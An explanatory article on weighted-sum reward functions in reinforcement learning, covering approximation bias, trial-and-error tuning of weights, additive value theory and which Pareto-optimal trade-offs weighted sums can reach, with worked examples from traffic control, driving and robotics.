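# Rewards built as weighted sums: approximation bias, tuning cost and the limits of choosing weights by trial and error

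## What is a weighted-sum reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns from the results of its actions. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In a board game, the reward comes from the rules. For driving or walking, a person has to define it, usually by measuring several aspects of the behaviour, multiplying each measurement by a weight, and adding up the results. The total is a weighted-sum reward.

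Researchers call the measurements reward factors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Weak Preference Feedback*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) mention robot sensors as one source and, for language models, unit tests, grammar checkers and proof assistants. Such factors are usually easy to collect. But the overseer, meaning the person or group whose judgement the reward should express, must decide how much of one factor is worth giving up for another, because no sensor can measure that.

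### The basic terms

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, use a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty that is small enough to describe in full. The agent moves around a board of sixteen squares, with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in the way. It has 200 moves, and on each it can step in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only on the food square and only when the agent is not thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per move, and hunger returns after any move on which the agent did not eat.

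A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation. A good policy here is to fetch water when thirsty and otherwise go to the food and eat. The *task metric* is the overseer's measure of success, which here is the number of moves on which the agent is not hungry. The *reward* is the number the agent gets after a single move, and the simplest choice is 1 when it is not hungry and 0 when it is. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

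Most algorithms also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a meal ten moves away still counts for 0.90 of a meal now, but with γ = 0.5 it counts for about 0.001, and the agent has almost no reason to walk to it.

Under the simple reward, the undiscounted return equals the task metric. But an agent that starts out moving at random eats so rarely that it has little to learn from, so designers often replace this reward with one that gives more frequent feedback. The return can then differ from the task metric.

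### The formula, and why only ratios matter

In symbols, a weighted-sum reward is

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where the z are the reward factors and the w are the weights.

The weighted-sum form comes partly from early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's true reward was a weighted sum of known features. They wanted to infer the weights because, although both could drive, neither believed he could state with confidence how driving well trades following distance against speed or lane changes. In a highway simulator, their algorithm learned from two-minute demonstrations of different driving styles. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for a careful style and +0.234 for a style in which the demonstrator hit as many cars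 as possible. They guaranteed that the resulting policy would perform about as well as the expert, but not that the learned weights would match the expert's.

The same paper contains the identity that makes weighted sums easy to analyse. Let Zᵢ(π) be the discounted total of factor i that policy π collects on average. The expected return of the policy is then

J(π) = w₁Z₁(π) + … + wₙZₙ(π)

so n totals are all one needs to know about a policy in order to score it. Now multiply every weight by the same positive number c. The expected return of every policy becomes c·J(π), and a policy that beat another before still beats it. The best policy has not changed. (A negative c would turn the whole ranking upside down.)

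Choosing n weights involves only n − 1 real choices, because once the designer has fixed one weight at 1 or −1, only its ratios to the others remain open. In geometric terms, only the direction of the weight vector matters (Shi and Knox, 2026, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*). Shi and Knox still choose a linear reward, partly because people can read it and partly because a designer can put any curvature into the factors themselves.

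The invariance concerns which policy is best, not how easily training finds it. Bukharin and colleagues point out that a sudden rise in the scale of the reward acts much like a sudden change in the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the policy.

### A traffic light's reward

Zhang, Yang and Zha (2019), in *Integrating independent and centralized multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signal network optimization*, trained one agent for each traffic light in a simulated road network. The agent's only decision is whether to keep the current phase or switch. Its reward, computed over intervals of five seconds, is

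R = −0.5q − 0.5wt − 0.5dl − 0.25em − fl + vl

The weight on vehicles passed (vl) is 1, so the other five weights are prices in vehicles.

| Factor | What it measures | Weight | Price of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, queue | Halted vehicles on the incoming lanes, added up over the readings in the interval | −0.5 | Half a vehicle passed |
| wt, waiting | Average minutes at a standstill on each lane, added up the same way | −0.5 | Half a vehicle passed |
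| dl, delay | 1 minus average speed over the speed limit, for each lane, added up the same way | −0.5 | Half a vehicle passed |
| em, emergency stops | Vehicles that lose more than 4.5 m/s of speed within a second | −0.25 | A quarter of a vehicle passed |
| fl, light changes | Changes of phase | −1 | One vehicle passed |
| vl, vehicles passed | Vehicles that get past the light | +1 | – |

Some of these trade-offs look odd. If nothing else changes, a controller that gets one more car across by forcing three emergency stops gains a quarter of a point. A halted car enters the queue term at every reading, so with one reading per second, the controller loses 2.5 points for a car that stands still for the whole interval, as much as for ten emergency stops. The units matter too. A weight of 0.5 per minute of waiting is equivalent to 0.0083 per second, and a designer who switched the clock to seconds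 but left the weight at 0.5 would make the penalty for waiting sixty times as large. The weights are also constant, so the twentieth car in the queue adds the same penalty as the first.

Zhang and colleagues use a second weighted sum on top of this one. The reward for the whole network is the sum of the individual lights' rewards, weighted by PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links, so that well-connected junctions count for more. For the six weights inside each light's reward, they build on earlier traffic studies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024), a revision of the 2023 paper, attributes those weights to extensive tuning across several publications.

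In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) take travel time as the task metric and argue that optimising a sum of other traffic measures is not guaranteed to minimise it. They propose basing the reward on queue length alone. In a simplified model where each car either stands still or moves freely, a car that stands still for one unit of time adds one to the queue count at that moment, so the queue lengths added up over time equal the total time that cars lose at the light. Dividing this total by the number of cars and adding the time an unobstructed trip takes gives the average travel time, so the other five factors are unnecessary in this model.

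Bukharin and colleagues hold instead that traffic control has no single optimal reward and that different situations call for different ones. The two positions are closer than they look. Someone who cares only about travel time doesn't need weights. But hard braking barely affects travel time, so an overseer who also wants to limit braking needs a second factor and a weight to balance it against travel time.

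### Outcomes and shaping terms

Designers add some terms to a reward to help the agent learn faster, even though those terms do not describe what the overseer wants. These shaping terms reward behaviour that the designers expect to lead to good results. In Hungry Thirsty, one reward from earlier work gives −0.05 when the agent is both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it is only hungry. The difference of 0.04 rewards drinking, which is not part of the task metric.

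Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and were confident that 13 used shaping. Some of these rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, others for steering straight or for not changing lanes. These habits are reasonable, but each is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty on lane changes also discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian room.

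*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, shows how a designer can add a term to the reward without changing the best policy. The designer assigns every state a number, called its potential, and adds the difference in potential to the reward whenever the agent moves from one state to another (with discounting, γ times the new potential minus the old one). The intermediate potentials cancel along any route, so the agent gains nothing extra by taking a detour or going in a circle. If a reward instead encourages progress but doesn't penalize going back, the agent can keep gaining reward by circling forever, a loophole that Knox and colleagues describe as common. The 1999 paper also proves that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

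The weight on an outcome reflects how much the overseer values it, and should change only if the overseer's view of the task changes. The weight on a shaping term is a training aid, which the designer can adjust freely and even fade out as the agent improves. The two kinds of weight look identical in a single sum. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated its shaping terms from its true reward.

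In the traffic light example, some factors are hard to classify as outcomes. Vehicles passed and emergency stops are fairly clearly outcomes. Queue, waiting and delay are too, but they overlap so heavily that the formula penalizes much the same thing three times. Light changes are harder to place. Shi and Knox recommend asking why each objective matters, and repeating the question until the answer is something fundamental. Light changes matter partly because of the yellow phase, but the queue and delay already include the time lost there. They may also matter because frequent changes are dangerous, in which case the factor stands in for a safety outcome that nobody measured.

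### How designers choose the weights

Reward designers mostly guess the weights, train an agent, look at the result and adjust. Knox and colleagues asked researchers behind the driving papers how they had designed their rewards. They received descriptions for eight papers, and in all eight cases the researchers had defined a linear reward and then revised its weights or factors by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

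Both samples are small, and the two studies share several authors. The driving papers give evidence for both the linear form and the tuning, but only within one field. The survey of practitioners covers the tuning but does not report how many of the rewards were weighted sums. Still, a practice this dominant in both samples is very unlikely to be rare elsewhere.

Language models can now write reward functions as code and revise them after each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems, reports that most of the resulting rewards are still weighted sums and that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

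### Three charges against the practice

Bukharin and colleagues propose that overseers rank the factors instead of weighting them. They make three criticisms of hand-built rewards, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: the rewards suffer from approximation bias, require extensive tuning, and are not granular enough for complex tasks.

Approximation bias is the error that remains with the best possible weights when the true objective is not a weighted sum of the chosen factors. Demonstrating it requires either a set of preferences that no weights can reproduce, or a thorough search over weights that still falls short on the task metric while some other combination of the same factors succeeds. A badly behaved agent is not enough, since poor weights or poor training could cause the same behavior. Most of the experiments in the 2023 paper could not have shown approximation bias. In its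 control and robotics tasks the score was itself a weighted sum, and in the traffic task it was chiefly the formula of Zhang and colleagues. The right weights have no approximation error when measured against such scores. Only the code-generation task used an independent measure, the number of programming problems solved.

Tuning cost is easier to measure. A researcher would count the training runs and working hours needed to reach a given level on the task metric, then compare them with the same count for an alternative, including the labour of setting the alternative up. The count depends heavily on how the designer searches for weights. For their main comparison, Bukharin and colleagues ordered the factors by importance and set the weights to β, β², β³ and so on, so they had to train only eight settings, one for each candidate value of β. Trying eight candidates for each of the five free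 ratios in the traffic reward would require 32,768 settings.

The complaint about granularity is the vaguest of the three. It plausibly means that a sum with fixed weights gives nearly the same reward to behaviours the overseer can tell apart, or that a large change in one factor is hard to see in the total. To support it, someone would have to find two such behaviours with nearly equal rewards and show what distinguishes them. If distinguishing them takes a new measurement, the list of factors was incomplete, and adding that measurement fixes the problem. If the existing factors are enough but their weighted sum fails to separate the behaviours, the complaint is the same as approximation bias. The abstract of the 2024 revision omits the list of complaints and instead cites the factors' differing scales and the dependencies between them, which is mainly a complaint about how hard the weights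 are to find.

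## When can a weighted sum express what the overseer wants?

Approximation bias, poor weights and imperfect training can all leave the overseer with a disappointing policy. To tell them apart, let J\*(π) be the value that the overseer places on policy π, and let π(w) be the policy with the highest expected return under the weights w. Suppose the designer chose the weights w₀ and training produced the policy π₀. The loss compared with the best possible policy is then the sum of three parts:

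| Source of the loss | Size |
|---|---|
| Approximation bias | max over π of J\*(π), minus max over w of J\*(π(w)) |
| Poor weights | max over w of J\*(π(w)), minus J\*(π(w₀)) |
| Imperfect training | J\*(π(w₀)) − J\*(π₀) |

Tuning can reduce the loss from poor weights, but the approximation bias stays the same however long the designer searches. The loss from imperfect training can be negative if the agent fails to find behaviour that the reward favours but the overseer dislikes.

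This definition measures bias as regret, the value lost by acting on the wrong reward. Bias can also be measured as the error in the weighted sum itself. Let V(x) be the true value of an outcome x and z(x) its factors. The error is the smallest ζ for which some weights w satisfy |V(x) − w·z(x)| ≤ ζ for every x. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) uses a bound of this kind for bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees its reward. The error adds a term to the regret bound that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so more experience does not remove it.

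An error in the reward, however large, causes regret only if it changes which behaviour ranks highest. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives an example with two options, worth 20 and 3, and a linear model whose single adjustable weight cannot match both values. Every estimate from this model still ranks the first option higher, so the agent chooses correctly. The same is true if the second option is worth 18.

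### When values add up

Decision analysts have long studied when a person's preferences fit an additive value function,

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

in which each factor has its own curve vᵢ. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, restate the classic result: with three or more factors, such a function exists if and only if the factors are *mutually preferentially independent*. Split the factors into any two groups and write an outcome as (a, b), where a gives the levels in one group and b the levels in the other. Then

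if (a, b) ≽ (a′, b), then (a, b′) ≽ (a′, b′) for every b′

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". For a traffic light, the extra waiting that an overseer would accept to avoid one emergency stop must not depend on how many cars got through.

With only two factors, this condition is too weak because each group holds a single factor, leaving no trade-offs within it to compare. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives the extra requirement, the Reidemeister condition. Roughly, if trades of space against money balance in three corners of a grid of house sizes and prices, the matching trade must balance in the fourth. Morton describes a buyer whose preferences violate this condition, because extra space in a cheap house is good for parties, but an expensive house leaves the buyer no money for parties and the extra space is just more to clean.

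These conditions concern outcomes that are certain. Training maximises an expected value, so the overseer's preferences between gambles matter too, and for those the condition is stricter. *Additive independence* requires that only the odds for each factor taken separately make a difference. For two factors, this means

½(x₁, x₂) + ½(y₁, y₂) ~ ½(x₁, y₂) + ½(y₁, x₂)

where ½ is the chance of each outcome and ~ means "is exactly as good as". Suppose half of one taxi service's trips are fast and smooth and the other half slow and rough. A rival's trips are half fast and rough, half slow and smooth. Any sum of a speed score and a comfort score gives the two services the same expected value. An overseer who especially dislikes trips that are both slow and rough would choose the rival, and no additive function can express that.

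A weighted sum also requires every curve vᵢ to be a straight line, so that each extra unit of a factor is worth as much as the last. Decision analysts do not usually assume this. Smith and Dyer mention a study for the US Air Force with 134 factors, in which the project teams agreed on whether each curve was straight, concave, convex or S-shaped.

Even when preferences are additive, an analyst can get the curves wrong. In one of Smith and Dyer's examples, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the preferences are additive. But if an analyst asks which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, whereas the additive function requires 0.447. Curves built from the natural answers give a sum that can rank lives in the wrong order. The logarithm is also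 undefined at a length of zero. Morton uses that case to argue that a weighted sum of length and quality makes no sense for health gains, since an extension of no length is worthless however good the health. Health economists instead multiply length by quality.

### Correct answers and clear answers

Suppose an overseer judges answers on two yes-or-no factors, whether the answer is correct (c) and whether it is clear (l). Clarity makes a correct answer more useful but a wrong answer more misleading. The table gives the overseer's true values next to the scores from the best-fitting weighted sum, first when half of all answers are correct and then when 90% are. In both cases, half of the correct answers and half of the wrong answers are clear.

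| Answer | True value | Fitted score, 50% correct | Fitted score, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1 | 0.625 | 0.925 |
| Correct but unclear | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.575 |
| Wrong and unclear | 0 | −0.375 | −0.675 |
| Wrong but clear | −1 | −0.625 | −0.325 |

No single weight on clarity gives the right order, because the weight would have to be positive to put the first row above the second and negative to put the third above the fourth. The overseer's preference about clarity reverses when correctness changes, so preferential independence fails.

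The fitted scores come from least squares, which minimises the average squared gap between the score and the true value. (The fit includes a constant, which shifts all four scores equally and has no effect on their order.) The weight on correctness is 1.25 in both cases. The weight on clarity is the average effect of clarity over all answers. If p is the share of correct answers, that is

0.5p − 1(1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

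This equals −0.25 when half the answers are correct and +0.35 when 90% are, changing sign at p = 2/3. With −0.25, the reward ranks correct but unclear answers above correct and clear ones. With +0.35, it ranks correct answers in the right order but ranks clear wrong answers above unclear wrong ones.

To express this as regret, suppose the agent gets a share p of the questions right, knows which ones, and controls only how clearly it writes. The best policy is to write clearly when right and unclearly when wrong, which has an average value of p. If the weight on clarity is positive, the agent always writes clearly, and the average is 2p − 1. If the weight is negative, it never writes clearly, and the average is p/2. A weight of zero gives it no reason to prefer either. With p = 0.9, the best policy averages 0.9, always writing clearly averages 0.8, and never writing clearly averages 0.45.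 The approximation bias is therefore 0.1, and a designer who picks a negative weight loses a further 0.35 because of that choice.

The overseer's values are the same in both fitted columns, but the best weight on clarity changes sign. When the form of the reward is wrong, the best weights depend on how the agent behaves as well as on what the overseer wants, and training changes that behaviour. Weights fitted to the answers of a half-trained model will still penalise clarity after most of its answers have become correct.

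### Thresholds and diminishing returns

Often the factors don't interact, but the overseer's preference isn't proportional to one of them. Under a penalty on total waiting time, one driver who waits ten minutes counts the same as ten drivers who wait one minute each. Most people would find the first case worse. Squaring each driver's wait before adding gives 100 for the first case and 10 for the second. The reward is still a weighted sum, with the sum of squared waits replacing total waiting time as a factor.

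Thresholds are an extreme case. If a hospital robot's noise matters only above the level that wakes patients, a constant weight on decibels is too high below that level and probably too low above it. A factor that equals 1 when the robot exceeds the level and 0 otherwise fixes this. For some language models, designers go further and set the whole score to zero when a response fails an essential criterion, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes, so that credit for lesser criteria cannot offset the failure.

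### Missing factors

If something the overseer cares about is not among the factors, the reward does not account for it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress but ignores the passenger's experience, which may produce a car that accelerates and jerks in ways that passengers dislike. Changing the weights on the existing factors cannot reliably fix this, and neither can ranking the factors instead of weighting them. Bukharin and colleagues, whose method uses such a ranking, accept that it is unsuitable when the factors are insufficient to model the true reward, and suggest learning from human preferences then.

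*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares models that predict preferences from stated criteria with models trained on the full text. On upvotes for stories, the criteria reach an AUC of 0.665 and the full-text model reaches 0.792. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred item above a randomly chosen other one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Adding the part of the full-text model's ranking that the criteria could not reconstruct closes 85% of the gap for stories and 59% for data from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A good deal of what drives these preferences seems to lie outside the stated criteria.

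In the same work, however, there was no detectable difference between the outputs selected by the criteria and those selected by the preference model when one model wrote 16 candidates for each prompt. Missing factors may matter less when all the candidates come from one source and resemble each other. But training can move behaviour much further from its starting point than picking one of 16 candidates does.

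### Value that depends on a whole episode

Suppose a robot picks up ten parts, each a bolt or a nut, and only matched pairs are useful. Five of each makes five pairs, while ten bolts or ten nuts make none. No weighted sum of the two counts can score the mixed collection above both of the others, because its score is always the average of theirs. Pareto fronts that bend inwards pose a closely related problem.

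Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result about such cases. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Consider an overseer who ranks policies by some rule applied to the expected discounted totals of several factors. If any Markovian reward reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum of the factors does too. Their theorem rules out several natural rules, except in degenerate cases:

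- maximising the factor with the lowest total
- putting one factor strictly ahead of another
- counting how many factors reach a target
- maximising one factor once another has reached a target

The theorem implies that if the overseer cares only about totals, a designer gains nothing by combining the factors at each step in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. It does not cover the correct-and-clear example, because there the overseer cares whether the same answer is both correct and clear, which cannot be determined from the two totals.

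Risk causes a similar difficulty. An overseer might prefer a return of 5 for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate show that a Markovian reward cannot express this kind of caution when it is defined as a nonlinear function of an episode's return. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) similarly shows that, for each of three ways of defining a task, some environments have tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

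These results depend on what the reward has to reproduce. Skalse and Abate require it to rank every policy correctly, arguing that training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the order of the imperfect policies matters. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, some Markovian reward will do so for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The designer can also add memory to the state. If the robot's state includes its counts of bolts and nuts, the reward can be 1 for each completed pair, and the rewards then sum to the number of pairs. Such memory works when value depends on what happened within one episode, but not when the target is an average over many episodes, since no single episode contains that average.

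### Adding factors until the sum fits

A defender of weighted sums can reply that any of these functions becomes linear once the right factors are on the list. For the correct-and-clear example, the product cl is enough:

V = 0.5c − l + 1.5cl

This matches all four true values, and the weights stay the same whatever share of the answers is correct.

The reply is correct, but it becomes trivial in the extreme case, where a designer uses V itself as the only factor and gives it a weight of 1. Approximation bias therefore always depends on the list of factors, and the practical question is how much tuning a sufficient list requires. Eight factors have 28 pairwise products, so including all of them raises the number of weights from 8 to 36 and the number of free ratios from 7 to 35. Trying eight values for each ratio would take about 2 million settings without the products and about 4 × 10³¹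 with them. Pairwise products may not be enough either. There are 56 products of three factors, and representing every possible function of eight yes-or-no factors takes 255 terms. Adding products also makes the weights harder to interpret. In the formula above, the weight of −1 on clarity is the value of clarity in a wrong answer, but someone skimming the reward could easily mistake it for a general penalty on clear writing.

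A designer who knows which factors interact can add just those products and avoid the large counts. Another option is to learn the factors from data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests training a neural network as the reward and then using the outputs of its second-to-last layer as factors. The reward is then a weighted sum of these factors, but nobody can say what they mean.

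Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the factors readable. For example, a kitchen robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. They ask people to compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a single factor, such as stove distance. From the answers they learn a reshaped factor that is constant when the stove is off. A weighted sum of the reshaped factors then works in both contexts. In simulation, after 100 queries to learn the reshaping, the method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to learn a new reward equally accurately. The simulated users' true rewards were themselves linear in reshaped factors, so these tests assume that reshaping can make a weighted sum work. A study with 12 people showed that real users could answer the questions.

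### Evidence that the form itself causes failures

The most direct test of whether people's judgements are weighted sums comes from peer review. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, in which reviewers scored each paper on several criteria and gave an overall rating. The model can be adjusted from fully flexible to exactly linear. Cross-validation chose the flexible end, and the exactly linear version had the largest error on held-out reviews. The effect of raising one criterion's score depended substantially on the other scores, so the ratings were not additive, even allowing for a curved scale on each criterion.

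*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) found no such problem. A linear utility predicted participants' choices as well as language models did, even though the models could read the participants' explanations. The objectives were summary statistics for a whole allocation policy, such as life years gained per donor. Perhaps people trade off averages more evenly than the merits of a single paper, where one fatal flaw can make the other scores irrelevant.

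Neither study trained an agent on the fitted values, and a poor description of judgements can still lead to good decisions. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that linear models predict well even when the true relationship is not linear, provided that a higher value on each factor predicts a better outcome whatever the other factors are. Clarity does not meet that condition in the example above. Even so, the sum fitted when 90% of answers are correct explains 77% of the variance in true value. Its errors are small for the correct answers and large for the few wrong ones. Those errors would be tolerable in a forecast, but an agent trained on the score would learn to write its wrong answers clearly.

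Simulations can be used to roughly compare the effects of a wrong functional form with those of wrong weights. Durbach (2003), in *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, gave simulated decision makers a multiplicative utility, let an additive model choose for them, and recorded the chosen option's rank under the true utility, with 1 as the best.

| Flaw in the additive model | None | Moderate | Severe |
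|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors in each weight (up to 0.05, up to 0.1) | 1.53 | 1.97 | 2.90 |
| Missing factors (one, two) | 2.41 | 3.22 | 4.12 |
| Mixing of factors that violates independence (10%, 30%) | 3.07 | 3.14 | 3.55 |
| Cruder curves (two line segments, one, instead of four) | 2.99 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

Each row averages over the other flaws in the same experiment, so only changes within a row are meaningful, and a "severe" flaw in one row is not equivalent to one in another. Still, missing factors and large weight errors did much more damage than violations of independence. Durbach notes that the curves he used happened to suit a straight line, and that straight lines did extremely poorly in earlier simulations by Stewart (1996), which used other shapes. Stewart found that additive models do well if the flaws are moderate and the analyst models the changing value of each factor. *Simplified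 approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995) likewise finds that the form of aggregation matters far less than the accuracy of the individual curves. If this carries over to rewards, straight lines and missing factors are bigger risks than adding the factors up. But these models were used to choose from a fixed list of options, whereas a trained agent searches for behaviour that scores well and is more likely to find the places where the score is wrong.

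There is little evidence of approximation bias in trained agents. In the traffic experiment of Bukharin and colleagues, the policy trained on ranked factors scored significantly higher on the six-factor formula than a policy trained on the formula itself. They suggest that a linear combination can mask a significant change in one factor. But both policies were scored on that formula, so the difference must have come from how well each reward supported learning.

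Many of the serious faults in the published driving rewards look like faults in the weights. Knox and colleagues calculated returns for nine rewards and found that seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked. In the simplest case, a full trip adds P for progress and a collision subtracts C, so the return is P/2 − C for the crash and 0 for staying parked. Any C above P/2 therefore ranks staying parked above crashing. The other two rewards passed this test but still allowed far too many collisions, which a larger penalty would also fix.

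Comparisons between ways of combining scores also often leave it unclear whether a weighted sum did worse because of its form or its weights. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), learned combinations of ten automated judges predicted preferences better than fixed rules did. But the linear baselines rescaled either the average of the ten judges or the single best judge, so neither fitted a separate weight for each judge. *FACES* (2026) applied four rules to the same 1,829 responses from emotional-support conversations. Among the top quarter under the linear rule, 11 responses (2.4%) were critical failures, compared with none under the three nonlinear rules. This shows the risk of letting high scores on some factors offset low scores on others, but other weights might have kept those 11 responses out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a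 tighter design to study training itself, with controls that keep the criteria and optimiser fixed and change only how the criteria combine. To isolate approximation bias, such an experiment would also have to search for the best weights in the linear arm.

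## Can some choice of weights reach every good trade-off?

Tuning weights by trial and error can produce the balance an overseer wants only if some setting of the weights leads to it. Whether such a setting exists depends on the shape of the set of outcomes the agent can achieve. The question is widely relevant because, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine several objectives in sequential decision problems.

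### The Pareto front and the convex hull

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every factor and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A policy is *weakly* Pareto optimal if no other policy beats it on every factor. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which no option scores above 0.8 on the first factor. An option scoring (0.8, 0.2) is therefore weakly Pareto optimal, but an option scoring (0.8, 0.7) dominates it.

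With two factors, each policy is a point (x, y) on a chart. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, w₁x + w₂y = c, and the weights set its slope. Raising the score moves the line outwards, so the best policy is the last point the line touches. That point is always on the edge of the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. A point in a dent, inside the band, is never the last one the line touches, whatever the weights.

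Suppose some mixture of policies A and B, pA + (1 − p)B, is better than policy C on every factor. The mixture then has a higher weighted score than C for any positive weights. Its score is p times A's score plus (1 − p) times B's, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. At least one of A and B therefore outscores C, even if neither is better than C on every factor.

### Three policies

Suppose a delivery robot has three deterministic policies, meaning that each always takes the same action in the same situation. Their scores on speed and safety are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If w is the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety, they score as follows:

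| Weight on speed | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The better of the two extremes always scores at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4). A designer who raises the weight on speed from 0.49 to 0.51 in search of a compromise switches directly from the safest policy to the fastest.

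*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example from mining. One site holds only the first of two minerals, another holds only the second, and a third holds smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it allows them to serve clients with different interests, but no prices for the two minerals would make it the most valuable site.

Sudden jumps are typical of weighted sums. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable score is a piecewise linear function of the weights. The best policy's totals change only at the kinks, where two straight pieces meet. Even a compromise on the hull can be easy to miss. A policy scoring (6, 6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, but one scoring (5.1, 5.1) would win only between 0.49 and 0.51.

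### Letting the agent flip a coin

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the robot need not be deterministic. If it flips a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two extreme policies, it averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both factors. Once the designer allows such policies, (4, 4) is no longer on the Pareto front, so the designer loses nothing if no choice of weights reaches it.

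Qiu and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed episode length, every weakly Pareto-optimal stochastic policy maximises a weighted sum for some non-negative weights. This holds because the expected totals of all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. The policies that maximise a weighted sum with strictly positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. If only deterministic policies are allowed, positive weights still lead to a Pareto-optimal policy, but some Pareto-optimal policies maximise no weighted sum.

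This result is of limited use to someone who wants (5, 5). With equal weights, the coin flip scores 5, but so do both extremes and every other mixture of them, so training may return any of these. With any other weights, one of the extremes scores higher than the coin flip. Skalse and Abate show that no Markovian reward can make a randomised policy the only optimal one, because if two actions are both optimal in some state, always taking either one is optimal too. A designer who wants the mixture has to train the two extremes and set the odds by hand.

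Randomising may also be unacceptable. The 2014 survey mentions clinical treatment, where deciding a patient's care by coin flip may be inappropriate. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds the example of a dam, where a policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir would be catastrophic for the town below, however good its other outcomes.

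Sometimes the agent can mix its choices over time instead. In an example that the survey adapts from White (1982), an agent chooses at every step between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two gives a higher total on both factors than always taking the third. At 0.9, the totals are about (15.8, 14.2) compared with (10, 10). Alternating makes every episode balanced without any randomness, although the agent has to remember which reward it took last. This works when gains on one factor can make up for losses on the other later in the same episode. It doesn't work for a robot that has already hit someone, because driving slowly afterwards can't make up for the collision.

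### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

The coin-flipping robot averages (5, 5), but it never has a (5, 5) episode. Half its trips are fast and unsafe, and the other half are safe and very slow. Whether this matters depends on what the overseer scores. Let Z be the totals from one episode and u the overseer's scoring rule. The overseer can score the average outcome, u(E[Z]), which researchers call *scalarised expected returns*, or score each episode and average the scores, E[u(Z)], which they call *expected scalarised returns*.

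The table compares equal weights with a rule that takes the lower of the two scores.

| Policy | Equal weights, either way | Lower score, applied to the average | Lower score, averaged over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between the extremes | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The order of the two operations makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it determines which policy is best under the other rule. The *Practical Guide* illustrates the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days compensate for late ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time.

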